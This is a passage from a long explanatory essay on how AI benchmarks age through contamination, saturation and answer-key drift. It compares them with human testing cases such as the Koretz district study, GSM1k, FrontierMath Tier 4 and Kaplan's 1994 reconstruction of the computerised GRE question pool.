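Evaluators could look for item drift by calculating the same statistics separately for each generation of models. A question about who holds an office might look normal among models from 2023 but suspicious among models from 2026, because the better-informed models' answers no longer match the answer key. Evaluators would then know which keys to check without rereading the whole benchmark every year.

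### Is there a general ability behind the scores?

Even with sound items, it is hard to tell whether AI progress is general. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines how well such evaluations measure the abilities they claim to measure. Kearns analysed the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning and language problems. In a standard factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. This factor looked like general ability, but model size explained almost half of the variation in it, and Kearns suspected that it was largely a stand-in for size.

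He therefore built a model in which size affects several capabilities and scores rise with each capability along an S-shaped curve. Instead of one dominant factor, this model had two large ones, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a smaller one with 14%. The curve seems to account for this change, because the shares were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when he kept the curve and left out size. The new model predicted results on held-out tasks with a smaller average error than an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

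So researchers can find one general ability or several in the same scores, depending on the curve they assume. Even a factor that explains most of the differences between models on one leaderboard may not explain progress from year to year. Similarly, general ability helps explain why some Norwegian conscripts outscored others in the same year, but it did not cause the rise in scores up to 1993.

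Norway tested nearly every young man for about 50 years, so researchers knew which population the results described. Kearns questions whether AI models form a population at all, since companies may release only those that do well in internal tests, and the models in use change quickly. Many models are also closely related. An earlier study that he reviews started with 3,862 models from a leaderboard and kept only 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Results from thousands of models can therefore provide much less independent evidence than results from thousands of conscripts.

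### Items that become easier

Items in human tests often become harder as the culture changes, so an old test can understate a new generation's ability. Contamination mostly makes benchmark items easier, so an old benchmark tends to overstate the ability of new models. The main exceptions are items with outdated answer keys.

These errors can cancel out in the total. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have leaked, and a model that would have answered 60 of them correctly without the leak gets all 100 right, a gain of 40 points. If it is also marked wrong on 40 other items because it gives current answers and the key is outdated, its total is the same as on a sound benchmark. Only the item-by-item results would show that 80 of its marks are wrong.

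The number of affected items may limit these methods more than the direction of the drift does. Differential item functioning analysis works well when most items have stayed the same, because it uses those items to estimate ability and match test-takers. In France, about three quarters of the items in the declining subtests showed no significant increase in difficulty, and performance on the other subtests was stable. If most of a benchmark has leaked, new models' totals are too high, and researchers will match them with older models that are more able. The few items that stayed secret will then appear to have become harder. To avoid this mistake, researchers need items they know the models have never seen, and they can't identify those from the scores alone.

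## Familiar questions, fresh questions and planted leaks

Researchers can test a model on unseen questions by writing a fresh form, a new test that matches an existing one in content and difficulty. They give both tests to the same takers. If a model scores 85% on the public benchmark and 77% on the fresh form, it may have benefited from earlier exposure to the public questions or close copies of them.

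Two IQ editions given to the same people show how far the old norms have aged, but benchmarks have no norms to age. When the same models score lower on a matched benchmark, either exposure had raised their scores on the familiar one or the two don't really match:

gap = effect of exposure + difference in difficulty

Scores from test-takers who have seen neither test can separate the effect of exposure from a difference in difficulty, because exposure can't affect those scores. If these test-takers score 3 points lower on the fresh form, the new questions are harder, and exposure explains only 5 points of the model's 8-point drop.

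### Third-graders and the test their schools knew

Education researchers used this design long before language models existed. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban school district after reports that almost every American state was scoring above the national average. The district bought ordinary multiple-choice tests from commercial publishers and published each school's results. It used what the researchers call Test C until 1986 and switched to Test B in 1987.

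The results are in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national median for pupils seven months into third grade, when the district tested them. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 in the last year of Test C, fell to 3.7 when the district switched to Test B and rose to 4.3 by 1990. The researchers then gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below the median for earlier third-graders on the same test.

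Test C's norms were seven years older than Test B's, so the researchers had to adjust for this before comparing the scores. On newer norms, the Test C score of 3.83 became 3.7, six months below the median school's score on Test B. The averages for all schools differed by nearly eight months, and one school scored more than three years lower on Test C than on Test B.

Two commercial tests may cover different material, so the researchers also wrote their own test, which matched the content of Test B but used other formats, including open-ended questions. Open-ended questions are harder for everyone, so the researchers gave both tests to pupils in other districts and used the results to put the scores on one scale. Lorrie Shepard, a member of the team, wrote in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that these were Colorado pupils who were equally unfamiliar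 with both tests. After this correction, the district's pupils still scored seven months lower on the new test than on Test B in mathematics, and three months lower in reading. The reading results on Test C were less consistent, with gaps of zero to three months.

A third comparison found almost no gap. The researchers gave 136 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with the same format but different questions, and the median pupil was at the 78th percentile in mathematics on both forms. Memorised answers and a lack of effort on tests that didn't count are therefore unlikely explanations for the other gaps, although Koretz and colleagues admit that practice on the official test a few weeks earlier could have hidden either effect.

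Pupils seem to have learned Test B's kind of question. In Shepard's example, a high-stakes test asked third-graders to circle one third of three ice cream cones, and the district's practice materials asked them to circle one third of three umbrellas. Many children who have practised only this version can't circle two thirds of three cones.

What a fresh form can detect therefore depends on how it differs from the original. A form with the same format can expose memorised answers, but it will miss preparation that works for any test of that format. In an interview with Rothman (1991), in *Question & Answer*, Koretz suggested keeping a second test that nobody teaches to as a permanent check, and being suspicious if scores rise sharply only on the test that matters.

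### How much the district study can bear

Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, objects that people treat these preliminary findings as proof although the study never appeared in a scholarly journal. The researchers had promised the district confidentiality, so the district and the tests are still unnamed, and nobody can repeat the study or compare what the tests covered. Another district pulled out weeks before testing because it feared being identified.

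Phelps also asks why anyone should expect equal scores on tests that different people wrote to different specifications. This is a good objection to the comparison with Test C, especially as the curriculum may have changed between 1986 and 1990. It is a weaker objection to the purpose-built test, which matched Test B's content and which the researchers had adjusted for difficulty. But the adjustment is right only if the Colorado pupils had studied a similar mix of topics, and outsiders can't check that without knowing the tests.

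His third objection is that if Test B really had high stakes, pupils should have tried harder on it and done worse on the parallel form, which didn't count. But the pressure was mainly on the schools, whose results the district published, and eight-year-olds may have tried equally hard on both forms. Phelps would not call published results high stakes at all. That matters for the American debate about school accountability, but much less for whether scores on the familiar test were too high.

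The study is reasonable evidence that scores in one district were inflated. It doesn't show how large the effect is elsewhere, so the figure of eight months shouldn't be quoted as a general estimate.

### GSM1k, a parallel form for AI models

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems that had been public since 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. They matched GSM1k to GSM8K on the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers, and kept GSM1k private.

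Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every model size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. For a model that solves about 70% of both sets, the choice of problems alone gives the difference in scores a margin of error of roughly 3.6 points either way. A drop of 8 points is well outside that margin, but a drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model means little unless other models in its family show a similar drop.

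Memorisation was probably part of the cause. Models more likely to generate GSM8K's own problems tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. The models with inflated scores could still do arithmetic: Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

A model that does as well on fresh questions as on familiar ones may still have seen the familiar ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had kept the test out of only that model's training data. They suspected that the strongest models had become good enough to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Fresh questions measure how much exposure raised a score, and exposure adds little to the score of a model that can already solve nearly everything.

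### Harder questions or remembered ones

*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that memorisation could explain a gap between scores on GSM8K and GSM1k, but other explanations fit just as well. The GSM1k problems might be harder in some way that nobody thought to match, or a model might have adapted to GSM8K's style without memorising any of its problems.

In one of three checks, Zhang and colleagues showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In another, fourteen people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K, so the new set may even be slightly easier. But that is only about 60 solved problems from each set, too few to detect a small difference.

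The last check was the closest parallel to the Colorado pupils. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B were trained on data too old to include GSM8K problems, and they scored about the same on both sets. But they are also very weak at arithmetic, and models that fail almost every problem will get similar scores on any two sets, even if one is much harder for a capable model.

*Excess Separability* suggests an easy additional check: testing whether a program can tell the two sets apart from superficial features alone. If its accuracy is near 50%, the matching worked, at least for those features. This automates the test in which people looked for the odd one out.

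A better control is a copy of the same model without the leak. *CoEval* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, until it had memorised 200 public science questions, then tested it on those and 100 fresh ones. Before this training, the model got 62.5% of the public questions and 53% of the fresh ones right. Afterwards it got 100% and 74%. The fresh questions were already about 10 points harder, so only the other 16 points of the final 26-point gap are the estimated effect of memorisation. With so few questions, the margin of error on that estimate could be as much as 15 points either way, so the experiment is more useful as a demonstration of the method than for its result.

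The model's score on the fresh questions also rose by 21 points. Training on leaked questions can evidently help a model answer new ones, though perhaps only by teaching it the expected answer format.

Many new benchmarks can't serve as fresh forms because their designers made them harder on purpose. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE and two other recent tests for AI agents, all more complex than the older SWE-bench and less likely to be in training data. Models had reached nearly 100% on SWE-bench and its variants, so we would expect lower scores on the newer tests even if nothing had leaked.

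### Changed tasks and recited answers in 2026

DeepSWE soon got a fresh version, MaxxBench, which takes 89 of its programming tasks and changes the requirements or the starting code, along with the tests that check the solution. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports how two recent models did on both versions of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 75.8% of its attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% of its attempts at the modified ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

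These drops of 13 and 16 points are larger than any on GSM1k, but less certain. If results on the two sets were unrelated, 89 tasks would leave a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The true margin is probably smaller, because each modified task is paired with an original. No model was known to be unfamiliar with both sets, so the modified tasks being harder could explain some of the drop. Some of the changes, such as requiring lowercase file names, seem too trivial to make a task harder.

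The drops don't show that DeepSWE's own tasks had leaked, because a developer can also train a model on many similar tasks without using the originals, much as the third-graders learned Test B's kind of question. To look for leaks, researchers check whether a model's output includes information found only in the test.

For example, one task in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers got Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden grading test checks, although they appear nowhere in the task. Choral ranges are textbook knowledge, so this could have been a good guess. But when asked for its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, while its predecessor did so on only 6. In an earlier study that the paper cites, Kimi kept applying a hidden rule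 even after the task file had been edited to contradict it, which is hard to explain as guesswork.

Another method is to hide one of the answer options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 supplied the hidden option far less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. According to the paper, patterns in the other options may sometimes help the model guess, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it has seen the question.

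The clearest evidence comes from base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet trained to follow instructions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four of them keep writing after answering a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write the next problems of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, in their original order and with solutions, and it reproduced a typing error.

A model can sometimes recite a passage word for word without having trained on that exact text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which ran many experiments during the training of a single model, found that the model could complete 74.4% of a set of passages verbatim although it had never seen them in that form. But reciting a run of problems in the benchmark's order, with the solutions and a typing error, leaves little doubt that some copy of the test was in the training data.

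*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then marked every recited question wrong. This cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which recited little, lost only 1.5 points.

The adjusted score is a lower limit, because ERNIE could presumably have solved many of those questions anyway. The published figures are also enough to calculate how often ERNIE was right on the questions it did not recite.

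| Benchmark | Share recited | Original score | Score with recited questions marked wrong | Share right among the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97% |
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% |

On GSM8K, ERNIE got about 92% of the recited questions right and 86% of the others, a difference of 6 points, whereas the adjusted score suggests a loss of 74. The 86% may be too high, since the model could have trained on questions it didn't recite. The true effect of the leak is between 6 and 74 points, and a fresh form would narrow that range.

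### What practice does to people

All these studies try to detect exposure after the fact. Researchers can also create exposure deliberately, and with people they usually do this by giving the same test twice.

*Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of ways to write test questions by computer, summarises several meta-analyses of such retests. People who retake the identical test gain 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations on average, or about 6 points on an IQ scale. On an alternate form they gain 0.22 to 0.23, a little over 3 points, so more than half of the gain remains when the questions change. If the new questions differ only on the surface, people often gain almost as much as on the identical test.

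*Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* lists three common explanations for these gains. People may have improved at what the test measures, become better at this particular test, or become familiar with the material. The higher score is as valid as the original only if the first explanation is correct. People who retake an identical form can also remember answers, and *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* adds that recognising a question can make them less anxious.

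Scores rise until about the third test and then level off, according to a meta-analysis described in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*. *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning* reports that the gains can last up to seven years, although one study it cites found that they shrank after about three months.

Practice helps much more on some kinds of question than on others. In 1978 the makers of the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an American admissions test for graduate school, noticed that new questions in the analytical section were harder than their trials had predicted. Swinton, Wild and Wallmark (1983), in *Investigation of Practice Effects on Item Types*, suspected that people in the trials had already practised the same type of question earlier in the sitting. They gave randomly equivalent groups of about 1,400 people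 the same sections in different orders. People averaged 18.3 on one set of 40 "analysis of explanations" questions when they took it first, and 21.7 when they had just done another set of that type.

Nine of the twelve question types that Swinton and colleagues studied showed no clear practice effect. The GRE dropped the two most affected types in 1981. Questions tried out on practised takers look easier than they are, so a fresh form built from them will be too hard and will exaggerate the effect of exposure. Leaked questions cause a related error when test makers use them to link two editions.

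Exposure can also teach people a very narrow skill. In a randomised experiment that Shepard describes, children learned to convert either Roman numerals to Arabic or Arabic to Roman. Those tested on the opposite conversion scored 35 to 50 percentile points lower than those tested on the one they had practised.

### Planting test questions in training data

Experimenters can control a model's exposure to test questions far more precisely than a person's. For a fair comparison, *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) trained a clean version of each of three open models on general instructions and some of GSM8K's practice problems, and used the 1,319 test questions to make contaminated versions. It made other contaminated versions with paraphrases, which keep the numbers and answers but change the wording, so a filter that searches training data for exact matches would miss them.

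*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models from scratch on text containing different numbers of copies of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems that require written solutions. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size. The researchers then tested the models on two modified versions of MATH to find out whether they had learned any mathematics from the copies, and concluded that the gains came from memorisation.

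Training on even one copy of the test made a model much better at predicting the test's text. The researchers fitted curves to estimate how far the prediction error would fall if they trained on clean text with ever more computing power. A single copy pushed the error below the limit of those curves, which suggests that no amount of training on clean text could match it. Prediction error isn't the same as a benchmark score, however.

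Models also forget leaked questions. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that the advantage from these questions shrank as the amount of training text grew. With enough text, even questions that had appeared 12 times no longer made a significant difference. Questions that appeared early in training had the smallest effect. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the experiment while training a model with about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and again found significant forgetting.

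How quickly this happens seems to depend on the model's size. The 2024 study tracked forgetting in two versions of the open model OLMo, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The two forgetting curves nearly matched after the researchers rescaled one by the ratio of the models' sizes. In the MATH experiment, larger models lost their advantage more readily when they trained on more text than is usual for their size. But the models that showed this had between 34 and 93 million parameters, and the result may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

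An old leak is therefore less worrying than a recent one, other things being equal. After pre-training, companies train their models to follow instructions and solve tasks, and the effect of test questions that leak in at that stage has the least time to fade. The same questions may also end up in the training data of new models, because copies of a popular benchmark stay on the web. A person's practice effect is easier to date, because somebody can look up when the person took the earlier test.

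### Questionnaires that models already know

Researchers have started giving AI models personality questionnaires to measure their traits and values. Exposure is a different kind of problem for these questionnaires because they have no right answers to memorise. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models for prior exposure to four widely used questionnaires, including the Big Five Inventory, which measures traits such as extraversion.

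The evidence that models have memorized the items themselves is mixed. Given only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, models generated sentences that were on average no closer to the real item than a general definition of the trait was. When the researchers hid an item's key word, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", models supplied it 39% of the time on average. GPT-5 reached 79%, which is hard to do without having seen the questionnaire.

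Models did much better when tested on how the questionnaires work. They could nearly always identify which trait an item measured, and the best ones could give the number of points each answer earns, including on reverse-scored items. Han and colleagues then asked models to answer so that they would get a particular score. On a five-point scale, random answers would miss the target by 1.73 points on average. The 21 models missed by 0.45 and GPT-5 by 0.10.

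Much of what Han and colleagues treat as contamination could be ordinary understanding. Anyone who reads "reserved" can work out that the item is about extraversion and which answer an extravert would give. A model's ability to hit a target score on request also doesn't show that it adjusts its answers toward one when nobody asks.

Researchers could also write new items for the same traits, test them on people to check that they measure the same thing, and give models both the new questionnaire and the published one. If a model scored much higher on agreeableness on the published questionnaire, familiarity would be a likely cause. If it could produce a target score equally well on both, it would not need to have memorised anything, and keeping the items secret would not prevent it from doing so.

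## Surveys of benchmarks as they age

Fresh questions can show how far a single benchmark has aged. To look for general patterns, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 text-based benchmarks at one point in time. It examined how many had stopped separating the best models, and whether this was more common among older or public benchmarks.

They started with the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 model cards and technical reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the ones that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. The 60 are therefore mostly benchmarks that developers still report, and probably include too few of those that developers dropped because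 every new model did well on them.

By the paper's measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, and 14 of those very highly.

### How the saturation index works

The index compares the first and fifth models on a leaderboard. If s₁ and s₅ are their scores, written as fractions, then

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, or how much the gap would typically vary by chance with a different sample of questions. If the two models have the same score, R is 0 and the index S is 1. The larger the gap is relative to SE, the closer S gets to 0. Saturation counts as high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when S is at least 0.9.

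For a benchmark with n questions, the textbook formula is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n]

Akhtar and colleagues divided by √n instead of n, so 10,000 questions counted as 100. Their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest ones to look unsaturated just because of their size.

The choice between √n and n can change whether a benchmark counts as highly saturated. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 93% on 10,000 questions. With √n, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, R is 0.60 and the index is 0.70, just high enough to count as highly saturated. With n, the standard error is 0.34 points, R is 6 and the index is practically zero. The second result is more believable, because a lead of 200 questions out of 10,000 is very unlikely to be luck.

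Leaderboard scores contain errors that extra questions won't remove, such as differences in how evaluators prompted each model. These errors are a reason to use a larger standard error than the textbook one, but √n is not an estimate of them. The paper gives enough detail on five benchmarks to recalculate the index with the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index with √n | Index with n |
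|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

All five move to a lower category. When the researchers themselves replaced √n with n for all 60 benchmarks, only 11 (18.3%) kept their category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The survey is therefore decent evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but the claim that nearly half are saturated depends heavily on √n.

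The index also leaves out part of the paper's definition of saturation, which requires the top models to be statistically alike and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If they are alike but well below the ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. But the researchers use the best score so far as the ceiling, so the best model always reaches it. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its top models score only about 79%.

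### Age, size and secrecy

According to the paper's abstract, saturation rates rise with age. In the raw data, 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. If the three age groups were of similar size, the difference is two or three benchmarks.

A survey taken at a single point in time may also understate the effect of age. If developers abandon benchmarks once they saturate, the old ones still in use are those that lasted unusually well. Following the same benchmarks from their release would avoid this problem.

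Age did better in a regression that accounted for several other properties, where age and the number of questions were the two most consistent predictors. But the link with the number of questions is partly built into the index. For models scoring 95% and 93%, the index is 0.97 with 100 questions, 0.70 with 10,000 and 0.03 with a million. More questions do make a comparison more precise, but the regression can't show how much of the link comes from the benchmarks themselves and how much from the index's formula.

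The finding about secrecy is weaker still. Akhtar and colleagues report that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones and advise designers not to rely on hidden questions alone. But they compared only 4 private benchmarks with 56 public ones. If secrecy had no effect and each private benchmark had the overall 48% chance of being saturated, there would still be a 7% chance that none of the four was. So even that result would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. And if secrecy halved the rate, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time.

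The advice may still be right, because hiding questions doesn't stop models from getting better at answering them. The survey also found that expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. FrontierMath Tier 4 had both protections, since experts wrote its problems and nearly all of them were private.

### Fourteen months of FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. It launched in July 2025 with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each spending weeks turning their own research into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch AI once wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI (henry, 2026).

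henry puts the best score at launch at about 5% and the best score in September 2026 at 97.6%. Epoch AI's own pages supply most of the steps in between, and they also show that the test changed along the way.

| Model | Edition | Score | Private problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, at launch in July 2025 | original | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% | 18 of 48 |
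| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | revised | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | revised | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The launch score comes from Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction-market page that recorded it on launch day. Epoch AI reports GPT-5 Pro's result in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.4 Pro's in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and Claude Fable 5's in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last score to 98%.

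The editions differ because many of the original problems contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records 12 problems corrected and 7 removed, leaving 43, two of them public. All scores rose on the new edition, as we would expect.

The corrections can't explain most of the rise, though. Even if o4-mini had solved all 12 corrected problems as well as its original three, it would have scored 15 out of 41, or 37%. A change in the test conditions is harder to allow for. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, models were given ten times as many tokens, the small chunks of text in which they read and write, from November 2025. Some of the earlier models might have scored higher with the larger budget.

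Exposure to the problems is another possible explanation, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back, the opposite of what a leak would produce. At least 13 of the held-back problems must have remained after the revision. Unless Epoch AI has shared them since, GPT-6 Astra solved all or all but one of the remaining held-back problems without OpenAI having seen them.

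### What this does to a revision cycle

IQ norms drift at a standard rate of three points, or 0.2 standard deviations, a decade. A benchmark percentage has no comparable standard deviation, so the two speeds are hard to compare directly, but a hypothetical puzzle that only the most able 5% of people can solve gives a rough sense of scale. If ability follows a bell curve, the average would have to rise by about 3.6 standard deviations before 97.6% of people could solve the puzzle, which would take around 180 years. The best score on Tier 4 covered the same range in 14 months. This comparison favors AI somewhat, because the best model is not an average test-taker, but no reasonable adjustment would bring the two speeds close together.

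A publisher can revise an IQ test every 10 to 15 years because the norms drift by only 3 to 4.5 points in that time. A benchmark like Tier 4 would have been useless for most of that time. Its revision came 11 months after launch, and even that was late. Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review was finding fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and it released the corrected edition on 12 June. By then Claude Fable 5 could solve all but five of Tier 4's private problems. Three months later, a better model could gain only one more problem, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

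With so little time, a fixed date for the next edition makes little sense. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide in advance what will trigger a revision or retirement, such as the top models' scores becoming statistically indistinguishable. The replacement also has to be ready by then. Epoch AI managed this when Tier 4 saturated in September 2026. On the first of that month, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

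These problems will age one at a time, because they are public and each is open to contamination once somebody solves it. Epoch AI says it can correct for this by leaving out problems solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. The correction should work as long as enough unsolved problems remain.

### Why an item loses its information

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how a fixed set of items wears out. In their model, how well an item separates the best models depends on its difficulty b, the ability c of those models and the item's exposure e, which runs from 0 to 1:

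information = φ(b − c) × (1 − e)

The function φ is highest when difficulty equals ability and falls off on either side. An item that all the leading models get right, or all get wrong, doesn't help distinguish between them. Exposure further reduces any information an item provides.

Esposito and Zhang leave the exact shape of φ open, but a natural choice from the Rasch model is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. An item that the best models get right half the time has an information value of 0.25. If their ability rises by three units on the Rasch scale, p rises to 95% and the value drops to 0.045. If the item is also half exposed, the value drops to 0.023, about a tenth of the original 0.25.

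The benchmark's validity is the weighted sum of these values over all its items. The random error in its scores is inversely proportional to that sum, so halving the sum doubles the error. Exposure can also bias scores in one direction, for example when only one developer's model has seen the answers. The mathematical model accounts for this bias separately.

Age is not a term in the formula. It matters only because the ability of the best models and the exposure of the items tend to rise over time, which may be why age alone predicted so little in the survey. The formula also suggests why secrecy can fail to save a benchmark, since hiding the items keeps e low while c continues to rise. A larger benchmark lasts longer only if the extra questions are hard enough, because a thousand easy ones would add almost nothing to the sum.

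All of this is theory, and the formula assumes the effects of difficulty and exposure instead of estimating them from data. But the Erdős problems illustrate the claim that items can be too hard as well as too easy. In Epoch AI's first run, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. The saturation index for those results is 0.78, which would put an almost entirely unsolved benchmark in the highly saturated category. Akhtar and colleagues would presumably call it stagnated, but readers can only tell stagnation from saturation by looking at the scores as well as the index.

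Esposito and Zhang also assume that the cost of writing a useful item rises faster and faster as models improve, because fewer and fewer people can write one. They argue that a benchmark's producer captures only part of its value to society and so invests too little in keeping it valid. Tier 4 fits the assumption about cost, since each problem took weeks of expert work and the set lasted 14 months.

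### When saturation means mastery

Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is valid, top scores converging near its ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task. Saturation, where a benchmark stops separating models, is then a sign of progress, though an unwelcome one if the benchmark tests dangerous abilities.

There is some evidence of mastery on Tier 4. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. Its success on problems that OpenAI had not seen is also evidence against memorisation. But Tier 4 covers only questions that a mathematician has already answered and whose answers a computer can check. The Erdős problems require a proof or disproof of an open question, and the same model solved 3% of them within a budget of $300 per problem.

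A saturated benchmark can still show whether a new model can do the task at all. An IQ score only compares a person with other people, so it can't show mastery in this way.

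## Leaks and the security rules that followed

Two American cases from the 1980s and 1990s showed how hard it is to keep test questions secret. In one, test-takers memorized the questions during the exam. In the other, schools could read the tests before giving them, and the public judged those schools by the results. AI developers can learn benchmark questions in both ways.

### Kaplan and the computerised GRE

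In 1994 Kaplan Educational Centers, then the largest test-preparation company in the United States, sent about 20 employees to take the new computerised GRE. Each took the test once and tried to remember as many questions as possible. Together they recalled 70% to 80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). Kaplan showed the list to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the GRE, and otherwise kept it private.

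ETS had expected the format of the test to prevent this. The test was adaptive: a computer chose each question based on the person's earlier answers, so people did not all see the same questions. But everyone's questions came from the same pool. According to *ETS and Test Cheating*, an article by FairTest, an advocacy group critical of ETS, the test used one pool from November 1993 to September 1994 and a second for the next three months. The paper GRE had new questions at each of its four sittings a year, while the computerised test ran almost every day.

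A simple model shows why a small pool is so easy to reconstruct. If each of k people remembers m questions at random from a pool of N, the share they recover between them is on average

share = 1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

Kaplan showed ETS parts of about 200 questions. If that was three quarters of the pool, the pool held about 270 questions, and 20 people could have recovered those 200 by remembering only 18 each. They probably had to remember more, because their tests overlapped heavily and many would have memorised the same questions.

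If ETS had rotated ten pools of 270 questions at random, about two of the 20 people would have been tested on each pool, and together they would have recovered 13% of it. A later test-taker with Kaplan's whole list would have recognised about one question in eight instead of three in four. But ETS would have had to write 2,700 questions. "We don't have an infinite supply of questions," its president, Nancy Cole, told the Los Angeles Times.

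Court documents cited by FairTest show that two ETS test developers warned a year before the launch that a group might memorise parts of the pool and combine them. Cole later admitted in a deposition that one or two people with good memories could have given a later test-taker a substantial advantage.

ETS suspended the computerised test for the last week of December 1994, changed its procedures so that fewer people would see each question, and then offered the test less often. It also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement, breach of contract and fraud. The judge allowed only the copyright claim to proceed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams* (1998). Kaplan settled for $150,000 and promised not to copy ETS questions again. But *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reported that the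 judge also found that some questions had come up often enough to make cheating possible.

Kaplan had a commercial interest in the result. Cole pointed out that coaching firms made more money when the test was given on paper a few times a year, because they could run large classes before each sitting, than when it was given almost every day. That doesn't change how many questions Kaplan recovered. More importantly, Kaplan had no evidence that any student had cheated, so the case proves that the test was vulnerable, but not that anyone's score was too high.

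### Every state above average

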